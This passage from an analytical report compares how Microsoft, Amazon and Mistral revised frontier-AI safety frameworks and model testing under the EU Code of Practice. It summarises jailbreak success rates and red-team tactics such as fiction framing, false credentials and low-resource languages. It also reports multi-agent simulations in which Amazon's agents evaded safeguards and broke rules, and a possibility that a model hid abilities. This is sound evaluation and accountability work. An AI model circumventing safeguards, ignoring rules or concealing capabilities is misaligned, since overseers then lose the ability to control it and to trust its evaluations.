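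| Meaning of "frontier capabilities" | Defined | Not defined |
| Outside evaluators | Involved "as appropriate" | Involved in ways that suit the model's risk, by decision of staff independent of the developers |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After "material changes" to a model's risk profile |
| Monitoring of a model's written reasoning | Used "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
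| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of revisions | At the time of adoption, "where appropriate" | All material revisions within 30 days |

Risk modelling is probably the most valuable addition. For each tracked risk, Microsoft now works with outside experts to develop scenarios that set out who might attack, how an AI model could help, what technical obstacles the attacker would face, and how likely and severe the result would be. The scenarios determine what the testers look for. For example, if an amateur's main obstacle to making a pathogen were fixing failed laboratory steps, Microsoft could rule out that scenario early for a model that cannot help with this. The 2025 text had no such link between the tests and a path to harm.

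The new framework is also more concrete about how Microsoft looks for unfamiliar dangers. It adds open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of harms to look for, so they may find some that nobody had thought of. Both additions fall under risk identification, the dimension in which Microsoft had scored only 7%. However, they take up just two paragraphs, and Microsoft published no example of a risk model with them.

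Microsoft lowered its compute threshold for screening models, at least in the EU, from 10^26 FLOP to the AI Act's 10^25. But it also dropped the rule that it would screen any model it was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them. The 2025 framework clearly covered a small, efficient model that performs far better than is typical for its training compute. The 2026 version covers such a model only if a law does, unless Microsoft relies on its general statement that it assesses its "most advanced" models. Because the new threshold is tied to the law, Microsoft's policy would also cover fewer models if the EU raised its threshold.

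The fine-tuning rule fills an important gap for Microsoft, which builds many products on OpenAI's models. The European Commission's guidelines use the same one-third fraction to determine when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. If Microsoft does not know how much computation went into another company's model, it sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24. This is almost half the computation it used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, so ordinary adaptation of a model for a product will rarely reach it.

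Microsoft's rule on outside evaluators is longer than before but still leaves the company much discretion. Outsiders will sometimes test the model themselves and sometimes only review Microsoft's tests, whereas the Code normally requires outside testing for a systemic-risk model. The rule has improved in that people outside the development team now decide about outside involvement, and Microsoft will disclose the extent of that involvement "where applicable".

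### Longer intervals and two empty entries

Microsoft halved how often it reviews its framework to bring the schedule into line with regulation. The Code requires at least one check a year, which gave Microsoft a reason to promise less than before. The practical loss may be small, because the company should have discussed improvements around August 2025 under the old schedule but published no new version until February 2026.

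The change to the deeper assessments could matter more. Microsoft's examples of material changes are new fine-tuning and a decision to let customers fine-tune the model, both of which it controls. But a model can also become more dangerous because outsiders find better ways to use it, and deeper assessments on a fixed six-month schedule would catch this even if nobody at Microsoft had noticed. The company still repeats the general screening every six months, which reduces the problem, and the Code's six-monthly updates to the Model Report would reduce it further for Microsoft's most capable systemic-risk models.

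Microsoft's 2026 version still uses the term "frontier capabilities" but no longer defines it, a change that is easy to miss. The 2025 version defined it as a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one of the six broad abilities, or better performance than those models in most of the six. A model that only matched the best would never have reached the deeper assessment. Without a definition, Microsoft can now send more models to that assessment or fewer.

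Microsoft's framework lists loss of control and harmful manipulation in its appendix on capability thresholds but sets no thresholds for either. For both, Microsoft writes that it is "researching approaches" to testing models before release and to deciding how much risk is acceptable. Elsewhere in the framework, it promises to rate models from low to critical on every tracked ability, which it cannot do without criteria. For manipulation, it also bans customers from using its AI services to deceive people, which may deter some misuse but does not measure what a model can do.

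The Code also calls for measurable tiers and acceptance criteria for both risks. Microsoft may have given the AI Office a fuller framework than the one it published. The public evidence suggests that it has added the two risks missing from its earlier framework but has not yet worked out how to manage them.

Microsoft's 2026 framework no longer mentions automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which the 2025 version listed among the methods Microsoft used "as appropriate". Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and software can scan these steps for signs of deception or harmful plans. The 2026 section on monitoring instead has more detail on incidents, including investigations, reports to regulators and affected customers, and reviews afterwards. The deletion does not show that Microsoft stopped the monitoring, and the original promise was weak. Still,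 it is a strange deletion in a revision that added coverage of loss of control, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the few practical ways to notice that it is working against its operators.

Microsoft left some passages unchanged where the Code might have prompted a revision. It still promises security against most cybercrime groups and insiders only for models rated high or critical, and promises "robust baseline" protection for the rest. The Code requires protection against insiders and non-state attackers for nearly every systemic-risk model. Microsoft's baseline may be that strong, but the framework does not commit the company to that level.

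The sentence on internal audit and board oversight is also unchanged, although Campos thought the allocation of responsibility for risk was the Code's biggest demand. Microsoft also kept the exact wording of its promise to pause, while several leading labs were weakening their own promises.

### Microsoft's own explanation

In a change log at the end of the framework, Microsoft describes the 2026 version as a "One year update following finalization of the EU Code of Practice", and in the same sentence names New York's RAISE Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The log lists the two new risks, the new review schedule, the alignment of the framework's scope with regulation, the new timing of repeat assessments and the definition of substantial fine-tuning. It does not mention the deletion of the line on written reasoning, unless Microsoft counts that among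 "Other edits and additions for clarity and transparency".

The log is good evidence that the Code was one of the causes. Microsoft listed the Code first and had no obvious reason to credit EU rules with changes it would have made anyway. But Microsoft did not tie each edit to one set of rules. It attributed the less frequent deep assessments to "emerging industry standards", which suggests that it also looked at what its competitors were doing.

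Microsoft gives the general public a different account. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) mentions that the company updated the framework to address loss of control, but presents this as a response to AI agents acting more independently. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a blog post about that report, mentions neither the Code nor the framework. It describes a bigger project, which is to rewrite the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for all its AI products. Microsoft says it reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws for that rewrite.

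The two accounts are compatible. Agents probably made loss of control seem more urgent, and the Code made it difficult for a signatory to leave it off its list of risks. Agents are a less convincing explanation for covering harmful manipulation, which none of the less prepared firms did before the Code required it.

### How Microsoft tested MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1 came out on 2 June 2026, four months after the new framework. It is a sparse model, which means that only some of its parameters work on each token: about 35 billion of roughly one trillion. For such models the usual estimate of training computation counts only the active parameters. Microsoft AI gives 34.7 billion active parameters and 33.55 trillion tokens, so

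6 × 3.47 × 10^10 × 3.355 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 30% below the AI Act's threshold, but it excludes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. Pre-training took about 21 days on roughly 8,000 chips, an estimate based on Microsoft AI equating 51 hours of overhead with a tenth of the running time. The largest reinforcement-learning job used 4,864 newer chips. If each chip had run at the same useful speed as in pre-training, that job would have needed about 15 days to add the 3 × 10^24 FLOP required to reach the threshold. It would probably have needed longer, because most of the chips were generating text, which tends to use them less fully. The model is therefore more likely below the threshold than above it, but not by a comfortable margin.

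Microsoft AI's safety tests mostly asked whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Microsoft AI compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 across eight categories of harm and found that its own model struck a better balance in five, with some of the largest gains on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This reflects the approach Microsoft AI describes in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), which treats unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals as defects in the same training signal and weighs them by the severity of the potential harm.

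It also tried to get around the refusals with about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request or approach it step by step. Simple disguises worked in 4.4% of cases. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers worked in 26.8%, compared with 25.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 32.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The Claude and GPT figures include their providers' safety filters, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to Microsoft.

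Human red teamers also attacked the model during development, working through more than 2,170 scenarios in 15 rounds, each scenario lasting five to ten turns of conversation. They often succeeded by presenting a request as fiction, claiming professional credentials or escalating slowly from a harmless start. Microsoft AI used the results for further training and reports that attacks succeeded about 22% less often in the priority categories by the end.

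A separate Microsoft team and outside vendors found that the model reliably refused to give some content in English but gave it in languages such as Yoruba, Khmer and Malay. Microsoft AI added training data in the affected languages, which closed much of the gap. The internal testing rounds were mostly in English and did not cover the model's use of tools, an important omission because Microsoft advertises the model for agentic coding.

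Microsoft AI describes these tests in more detail than many companies would, but they do not show what the model could do for an attacker who gets past its refusals. That would require a test of dangerous capabilities or of uplift, meaning how much better people perform a harmful task with the model's help. Microsoft AI writes that such evaluations are "out of scope for this release". Since more than a quarter of the adaptive jailbreaks worked, it would be useful to know what knowledge attackers can get by using them.

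The omission does not seem to breach the framework. If MAI-Thinking-1 falls below the legal thresholds, the 2026 version does not require even the general screening. Under the 2025 version, Microsoft might have screened it as a model built for high performance, but probably would not have gone further, because it was not ahead of the best models. Microsoft AI writes that it "does not lead the field". On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 46.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.1%.

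Still, Microsoft could release a model as strong as MAI-Thinking-1 outside the framework, without publishing a test of whether it helps with weapons. Human raters slightly preferred the model to Sonnet 4.6, and it came within a point of Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro.

The other documents on the model add little about severe risks. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to the technical report for safety and gives no rating from low to critical, although Microsoft promises to publish ratings for models that go through the framework. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) follows the EU's template for describing training data and covers data sources and copyright. It includes a ticked box confirming that Microsoft has signed the Code.

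According to the Transparency Report, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses from July 2025 to June 2026. Its AI Red Team completed over 100 operations in 2025. These totals do not show whether anyone tested a model for loss of control. The report's case study on MAI models covers image generators, which raise different problems.

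### "Coming soon to the EU"

Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026 and brought it to the EU market ten weeks later, on 12 August. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), which covers a coding model released on the same day as MAI-Thinking-1, includes the phrase "coming soon to the EU" and lists MAI-Thinking-1 as the model that the coding model depends on. Microsoft gave no reason for the delay, but it might have been avoiding the Code or might have needed time to comply.

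The dates do not fit that suspicion well. The coding model was on sale in the EU from 2 June. If Microsoft made it by training the MAI-Thinking-1 base further, the European Commission would treat both as versions of one model, and holding one back would not have avoided any duties. If it is a smaller model distilled from MAI-Thinking-1, this argument fails. Waiting until August gave Microsoft no legal advantage either, since the duties already applied to new models in June and the Commission could impose fines by the time of the launch.

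An ordinary product launch is the more likely explanation. In June, customers had to request access to a private preview. Microsoft AI opened a public preview on 12 August, the day the model entered the EU market. The company may also have kept improving the model in the meantime, because its data summary lists training data collected as late as July 2026. If so, the tests published in June cover a slightly different version from the one Europeans can use.

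### Newer models under the same framework

Microsoft ties its screening to legal thresholds, which matters more for some of its newer models. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), published on 17 November, introduces MAI Cyber 2 Flash, a model for finding security flaws. The company says it beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. Skill at finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and a specialised model this cheap to run may well stay below 10^25 FLOP. It could then be among the best in the world at an ability the framework tracks without triggering the framework. Microsoft says it applies some of its strictest measures to systems with the most significant cyber capabilities, but it describes these measures as part of its general Responsible AI Standard.

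The Code is more likely to bind Microsoft through MAI-Base-2, which the company announced in October. According to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Business Insider, Microsoft has finished pre-training the model, which has 80 billion active parameters. Its training compute would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 21 trillion tokens and reach 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP after 30 trillion, the number Microsoft used for the main pre-training of the model's predecessor.

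Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, told staff that MAI-Base-2 outperforms the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That claim would make it harder for Microsoft to argue that MAI-Base-2 is too weak to need a deeper assessment. Microsoft's February 2026 framework lacks criteria for loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the company would need before selling a product built on the model in the EU.

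## Amazon: model tests before and after the Code

Microsoft rewrote its policy after the Code but published no test of whether its main model could help someone build a weapon. Amazon has apparently left its February 2025 policy unchanged, but it published detailed safety tests of Nova Premier days before the Code appeared and of Nova 2.0 Lite about six months after. The later tests of weapons and hacking are better. But the Nova 2.0 Lite tests cover the same three dangers as the earlier ones, and Amazon dropped the results that came closest to measuring loss of control, a risk the Code requires signatories to assess.

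### One threshold for each danger

Amazon wrote its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* to meet the Seoul commitments. SaferAI's researchers scored it at 18%, the same as Microsoft's first framework. It covers three risk areas and sets one "critical capability threshold" for each:

- **Weapons of mass destruction.** The model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
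- **Offensive cyber operations.** The model enables a moderately skilled person, such as somebody with undergraduate-level knowledge, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
- **Automated AI research.** The model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks, for instance by speeding up work on weapons.

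For weapons and hacking, Amazon counts only "material uplift", meaning help beyond what people can already get from public research and tools such as internet search.

These thresholds are high, and Amazon defines no lower ones. A model that can guide an amateur through most of the work on a weapon, but not the final steps, could move from medium to high on Microsoft's four-level scale. On Amazon's scale it would fall below the threshold, as would a model with no knowledge of weapons. Amazon's threshold can serve as the unreached tier that the Code requires, but the Code also calls for measurable tiers, and "material" uplift is hard to measure without specifying how much is material.

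Amazon tests its models with automated benchmarks, expert red teaming, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. It promises to begin with "maximal capability evaluations", which are meant to find the worst a model could do, and then to test separately whether the safeguards work.

If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon will not deploy it until it has added appropriate safeguards, and will delay deployment further if tests show that these are inadequate. The rule covers only deployment, so Amazon could keep training the model or using it internally. The testing team must report a crossed threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide on the release. Including the chief security officer brings in someone from outside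 the development team, which is part of what the Code calls for, but the framework does not mention the board or an internal audit.

### Nova Premier, July 2025

Amazon described Nova Premier, then its most capable model, in a technical report of 30 April 2025. The safety report, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), followed in July, although Amazon's framework promises such information "in connection with the launch". The safety report was written entirely by Amazon employees and compared the model with its predecessor, Nova Pro.

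The weapons evaluation began with four benchmarks. Nova Premier did only slightly better than Nova Pro on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, but much better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The second improvement is more worrying because an amateur would need help fixing failed experiments.

Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then put 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and ways of delivering an agent to the model. Three experts independently scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the questions and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely not answer. Krishna and colleagues report this as a 61% failure rate, which implies about 72 such questions in all. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

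Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. Amazon disclosed this finding but still declared the model safe. The two conclusions are compatible because the threshold is so high. But Nemesys's evaluation was not an uplift study as Amazon's own framework defines one. It did not compare people with and without the model, so it shows what the model would answer but doesn't measure how much those answers would help.

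Nova Premier scored higher than Nova Pro on tests of hacking knowledge but solved no more of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system or program to find a hidden string. Amazon's security staff also tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that evades detection and find unknown flaws in open-source software. They concluded that the model's refusals and content filters worked.

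That conclusion is about safeguards, whereas a maximal capability evaluation should measure what the model can do without them. In one challenge, a filter stopped Nova Premier before it could produce the final attack. In others, the model described the right strategy but did not carry it out. Krishna and colleagues thought this probably reflected its safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If they are right, the low score understates what the model could do for an attacker who gets around that training. The more reassuring possibility is that the model was not very good at hacking.

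Amazon tested Nova Premier's ability to automate AI research with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks. METR re-scored the model's work on six of them and found that every solution was either broken or well below the reference solutions. In a task to repair a damaged language model, Nova Premier worked out much of the hidden architecture from error messages but submitted a model that crashed.

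Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed on a research goal, with access to realistic tools. Another AI agent designed the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. Judge models then looked for unsafe use of tools, attempts to get around safeguards and disregard for the simulation's rules. They flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents and 17.4% of Nova Pro's, and found at least one problem in 56% of Premier's scenarios and 33% of Pro's. Amazon attributed the difference to the more complex behaviour of a more capable model. It added that nothing had crossed a critical threshold, but none of its thresholds covers rule-breaking. A model whose agents ignored their instructions in every simulation could still fall below the threshold for automating AI research.

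### Nova 2.0 Lite, January 2026

Amazon released Nova 2.0 Lite on 2 December 2025 and published its safety report eight weeks later. It is one of four Nova 2 models, and its name suggests a small one, so comparing it with Nova Premier is not a comparison of two flagships. But *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) calls it one of the family's most capable reasoning models, and its scores are close to Nova Premier's or higher.

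| Benchmark | What the model must do | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP-Chem | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Choose the right correction to a faulty laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | Find and correct such mistakes in its own words | 11% | 23% | 24% |
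| Virology Capabilities Test | Solve hard practical problems in virology | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, alone | Solve capture-the-flag challenges | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cybench, with guidance | Solve the same challenges with structured help | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

The virology test is new in this report. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on it, so both recent Nova models beat them. Amazon cites the experts' score to show that the test is hard, but does not discuss what its models' higher scores mean. A high score on written problems makes a proper uplift study more important, though it does not show that a novice could grow a virus with the model's help.

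Amazon now had a study, run by Nemesys with nearly 800 participants. It found the model below the overall threshold for weapons, but also found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and its monitoring for the relevant topics.

This is the best evidence in either report that tests affect what Amazon does. A company that tests only for appearances would have little reason to look for such a result, and even less to publish it. But Krishna and colleagues do not report the size of the effect, how Nemesys divided the participants into groups, how well the new filters worked, or whether Amazon added them before or after it released the model.

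Amazon added a test that uses pictures of 105 chemicals, some of them dangerous. The model has to recognise each substance from its structure and decide whether to answer. Nova 2.0 Lite deflected dangerous questions more reliably than Nova Premier but was less accurate.

The hacking tests also became more realistic. Besides the 40 Cybench challenges, Amazon used Hack The Box, a platform with simulated company networks. Some of the exercises were private, so the model could not have seen their solutions. The model worked first by itself, then with extra background where it had failed, and finally as an assistant to a person. Amazon found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security. The 7.5% gain it reports on Cybench is in percentage points, as the model went from solving one challenge alone to solving four. Most of the gain came from easy challenges, and three extra solutions are too few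 to support a strong conclusion.

On automated AI research, Amazon reports gains over the first Nova generation but gives no RE-Bench scores. Nova 2.0 Lite found a valid way to speed up a training script by trial and error. In another task it tried several model designs but overlooked the need to train them. METR again judged the model below the threshold. This time Amazon printed METR's statement instead of paraphrasing it, which makes the limits of the review easier to see. METR relied mainly on transcripts and scores supplied by Amazon, and gave an opinion only on AI research. Amazon's claim that external reviewers "concur that the model is safe for public release" is broader than METR's opinion.

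### Where loss of control and manipulation went

The table compares the two reports with what the Code requires for a systemic-risk model.

| Subject | Nova Premier (July 2025) | Nova 2.0 Lite (January 2026) | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Four benchmarks, 120 questions on biology | Five benchmarks, chemical images, study with nearly 800 people | Required |
| Cyber offence | Question sets, 40 challenges, malware and flaw-finding tests | Question sets, 40 challenges, malware tests, simulated networks | Required |
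| Loss of control | 100 multi-agent simulations, METR's search for sabotage and deception | No results | Required |
| Harmful manipulation | No results | No results | Required |
| Outside evaluators | Nemesys on biology, METR on AI research | Nemesys on all four kinds of weapon, METR on AI research | Normally required |
| Testing without safeguards | Filters active in some tests | Not stated | Evaluators get the version with the fewest safeguards |

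The multi-agent simulations were the closest Amazon came to testing for loss of control. The introduction to the 2026 report still lists "multi-agent stress tests" among its methods, but the report gives no results for them. METR had also read through high-stakes scenarios with Nova Premier, looking for sabotage, deception or cheating on the task. It found none, but noticed that filters had been running and advised Amazon to repeat some of the tests without them, in case the model had been hiding abilities. The 2026 report does not mention repeating them. METR did write that Amazon had given it information to help rule out a severe underestimate of the model's abilities.

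Amazon may have run the simulations again and left the results out. It could also argue that a model unable to do research by itself is unlikely to escape human control. That argument is reasonable for Nova 2.0 Lite, but it gets weaker as models improve, and a model does not need to be good at research to disable a safeguard. It was strange to drop the simulations when flagged behaviour had jumped so much from one model to the next.

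Neither report covers harmful manipulation. In 2026 Amazon listed social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) among the hacking skills it assessed, but gave no separate result for it. The Code is concerned with manipulation that shifts the beliefs of large populations, which is different from fooling an employee into revealing a password.

Amazon did not use an outside evaluator for hacking in either report. METR mostly reviewed Amazon's evidence and did not test the model, so its role was narrower than the outside testing the Code describes.

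None of this is necessarily a breach. Nova Premier was on the market before August 2025, so Amazon had until August 2027 to bring it into line. Nova 2.0 Lite had no such grace period, but the Code's safety chapter applies to it only if it counts as a systemic-risk model, which is unclear. If Amazon trained the model with less than 10^25 FLOP, it did more than it had to.

### How much the Code explains

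The Code is not an obvious cause of the better tests. Both reports present the work as a way of keeping commitments from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and neither mentions the Code. In the first report, Krishna and colleagues wrote that their weapons studies would become "progressively more rigorous" for future models, with more test questions and more expert reviewers. The large uplift study appears to carry out that plan. Developers had been following drafts of the Code for months by the time of the first report, so the drafts may have influenced the plan, but so may competition among labs to publish convincing safety reports.

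The changes themselves support the same conclusion. Amazon improved its tests for dangers it already covered but added nothing on loss of control or manipulation, where the Code required something new and its influence would have been easiest to recognise.

Amazon did not describe a broader approach elsewhere either. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure from October, at least two months after Amazon signed the Code, still names the same framework and the same three "critical risk domains". The safety report of January 2026 also cites the original framework.

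Web searches found no revised framework and no separate Amazon document for the EU or California, though they could have missed one on Amazon's own site. Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year but to update it only "as necessary", so it could have kept that promise without publishing anything. It may also have sent the AI Office a fuller document that covers all four specified risks without making it public, since the Code rarely requires companies to publish their frameworks. California's rule is stricter and has required large frontier developers to publish a framework on their websites since January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If that law covers Amazon, the company may consider its old framework sufficient.

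The lack of a new public framework is therefore weak evidence of what Amazon told regulators. But unlike Microsoft, Amazon has not publicly promised to test for loss of control or manipulation, so outsiders cannot hold it to such a promise.

The effect of European law is clearer in the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires. Amazon last updated its summary for Nova 2.0 Lite on 27 July 2026, six days before the European Commission could begin to impose fines. *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gives the summary a C+ for both transparency and usefulness, partly because it does not list the large public datasets Amazon used.

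### From Nova to Ergo

*Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Amazon was giving up most of its main Nova models, including Premier, to concentrate on a single frontier model. *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (eWEEK, 2026) gives Premier's retirement date as 14 September 2026. That is almost 11 months before the model's deadline under the AI Act, so Amazon would never have had to bring Premier, its best-documented model, into line with the Code. Nova 2.0 Lite was to continue.

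A different group, Frontier Model Research, built the new model, Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December with weights that anyone can download (Amazon, 2026). Amazon reports that Ergo beats OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on its internal software tasks, but not the newest closed models. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) quotes an analyst who thinks Ergo keeps Amazon "in the model game" without putting it ahead of any competitor.

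The Code's safety chapter may well apply to Ergo. According to Gupta, in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, the model has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. The amount of training data that would bring it to the legal threshold is therefore

10^25 / (6 × 5.5 × 10^10) ≈ 3 × 10^13 tokens

or about 30 trillion. With as much data as Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1, Ergo would reach 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP before any reinforcement learning. If it is over the line, Amazon gets no transition period, and it should have assessed all four specified risks and sent the AI Office at least an interim Model Report by the day of release. The public may have to wait longer. Amazon's earlier safety reports came out eight weeks or more after the models did, so a missing report in early December would mean little.

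Ergo will also be harder to defend with the arguments Amazon used for Nova. Amazon advertises that Ergo can carry out long, multi-step tasks on its own, so METR's finding that the Nova models could not automate AI research may not apply to it. Amazon may argue instead that Ergo adds little to what is already public, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scores higher on many of the same benchmarks. The framework's definition of uplift leaves room for that argument, and each strong open model makes it easier for the next model to pass.

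The safeguards are a bigger problem. Amazon called both Nova models safe because of their trained refusals, content filters and continuous monitoring. A user who runs Ergo on private hardware can leave out the filters, avoid Amazon's monitoring and try to train the refusals away. Amazon promises in its framework that its models will resist malicious fine-tuning, so it has at least considered the last of these risks. But when Nemesys found that Nova 2.0 Lite helped people plan radiological attacks, Amazon responded with better filters and more monitoring, neither of which would protect a copy of Ergo that somebody has already downloaded.

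## Mistral AI: signing the Code without having published a safety framework

Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, has offered models for anyone to download since that year, whereas Amazon released Ergo's weights in December 2026. Mistral has never published a safety framework, so outsiders cannot compare an earlier text with a later one, as they can for Microsoft.

In Seoul in May 2024, Mistral promised a safety framework by February 2025. METR still listed Mistral among the companies without one in December 2025, as did the Future of Life Institute in July 2026. Searches of Mistral's website and legal pages up to early December 2026 found no framework, no summary of one and no Model Report. A summary could still be in one of the documentation archives attached to Mistral's model pages, but otherwise the promise is 22 months overdue.

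Mistral has published some safety commitments. *Child abuse prevention*, for example, commits the company to principles for developing, deploying and maintaining its models so that they don't contribute to child sexual abuse. Mistral has published nothing similar on weapons or loss of control.

### Mistral's objections to the EU's rules

In early July 2025, a week before the Code came out, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined the heads of more than 40 other European companies in an open letter asking the EU to pause the AI Act's main obligations for two years. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping. Mistral still signed the Code within a month. It sells itself as the European alternative to American and Chinese developers, so refusing to sign, as Meta did, would have been awkward.

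The complaint about timing was partly fair. The Code came out more than two months late, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and developers then had 23 days before their duties began. A company with no framework could hardly have written a serious one in that time. But the Commission could not enforce those duties for another year, which artificialintelligenceact.eu describes as time for providers to work with the AI Office on meeting the standard.

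Mistral has also argued more broadly for simpler regulation. Its policy playbook for Europe asks for less fragmented and less repetitive rules and for faster ways to comply. In the foreword, Mensch warns that Europe's technological gap leaves its citizens, businesses and governments dependent on foreign companies. The economic argument is sound, because a framework and a testing team take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Google's. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral trained its newest flagship on a 10-megawatt cluster. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called this "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

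None of this explains why Mistral has not published the framework it promised at the Seoul summit. It made that promise more than a year before the Code existed, and it could decide for itself how long and detailed the framework would be. Cohere, which is also far smaller than the largest American developers, published one, though it is weak. METR has written example frameworks, including one for developers that have not reached the frontier, which a company short of staff could have used as a starting point.

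### Whether the safety chapter applies

The Code requires a safety framework only from providers of systemic-risk models. Mistral apparently does not consider its 2025 flagship, Mistral Large 3, a systemic-risk model. On its legal page for the model, Mistral classifies both the base model and the finished version as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk.

That may well be correct. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion work on each token, according to NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. It would therefore reach the AI Act's threshold after

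10^25 / (6 × 4.1 × 10^10) ≈ 4.1 × 10^13 tokens

or about 41 trillion. Mistral has not disclosed how many it used. NVIDIA lists the training data as "Undisclosed", and the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models really are, found no information on the pre-training data either.

Other developers' token counts allow a rough estimate of Large 3's training compute. If Mistral had used 33.55 trillion tokens, as Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1, training Large 3 would have taken 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 17% less than the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3, which is almost the same size as Large 3, on 14.8 trillion tokens. With that many tokens, Large 3 would have taken 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

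The hardware offers a second check. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 of NVIDIA's H200 chips. Each can do at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40% of that. Reaching the threshold would have taken

10^25 / (3,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 × 10^6 seconds

or 96 days. Mistral could have trained for that long, but it would have been a long run for a model of this size. Large 3 is more likely below the line than above it.

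Two older Mistral models may be above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, lists 33 models that it believes used at least that much. Mistral is the only developer on the list with headquarters in the EU. Epoch AI estimated the computation for the first Mistral Large from the reported cost of training and the price of renting chips, which together give the amount of chip time. An error of 10% would be enough to bring that model below the threshold.

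Epoch AI estimated the training computation of Mistral Large 2 from details of the earlier model, information about the training cluster and benchmark scores. When it tried the benchmark method on models whose training computation was known, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate for Large 2 were too high by that factor, the true figure would be about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

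| Model | Released | Basis of the estimate | Training compute | Deadline if it is a systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Epoch AI, from cost | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | August 2027 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Epoch AI, from several clues | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | August 2027 |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Microsoft's token count | 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP | On release |
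| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Microsoft's token count | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP before reinforcement learning | On release |

If Epoch AI is right about Large 2, Mistral has had a systemic-risk model since 2024 but has until August 2027 to make it comply. Mistral would also lose its claim to the "particular consideration" the Commission promised newcomers.

### Large 4 is a closer call

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, so training it on 34 trillion tokens would reach the threshold. Microsoft's token count would bring it within 2% of the threshold before any reinforcement learning, which also counts toward the total.

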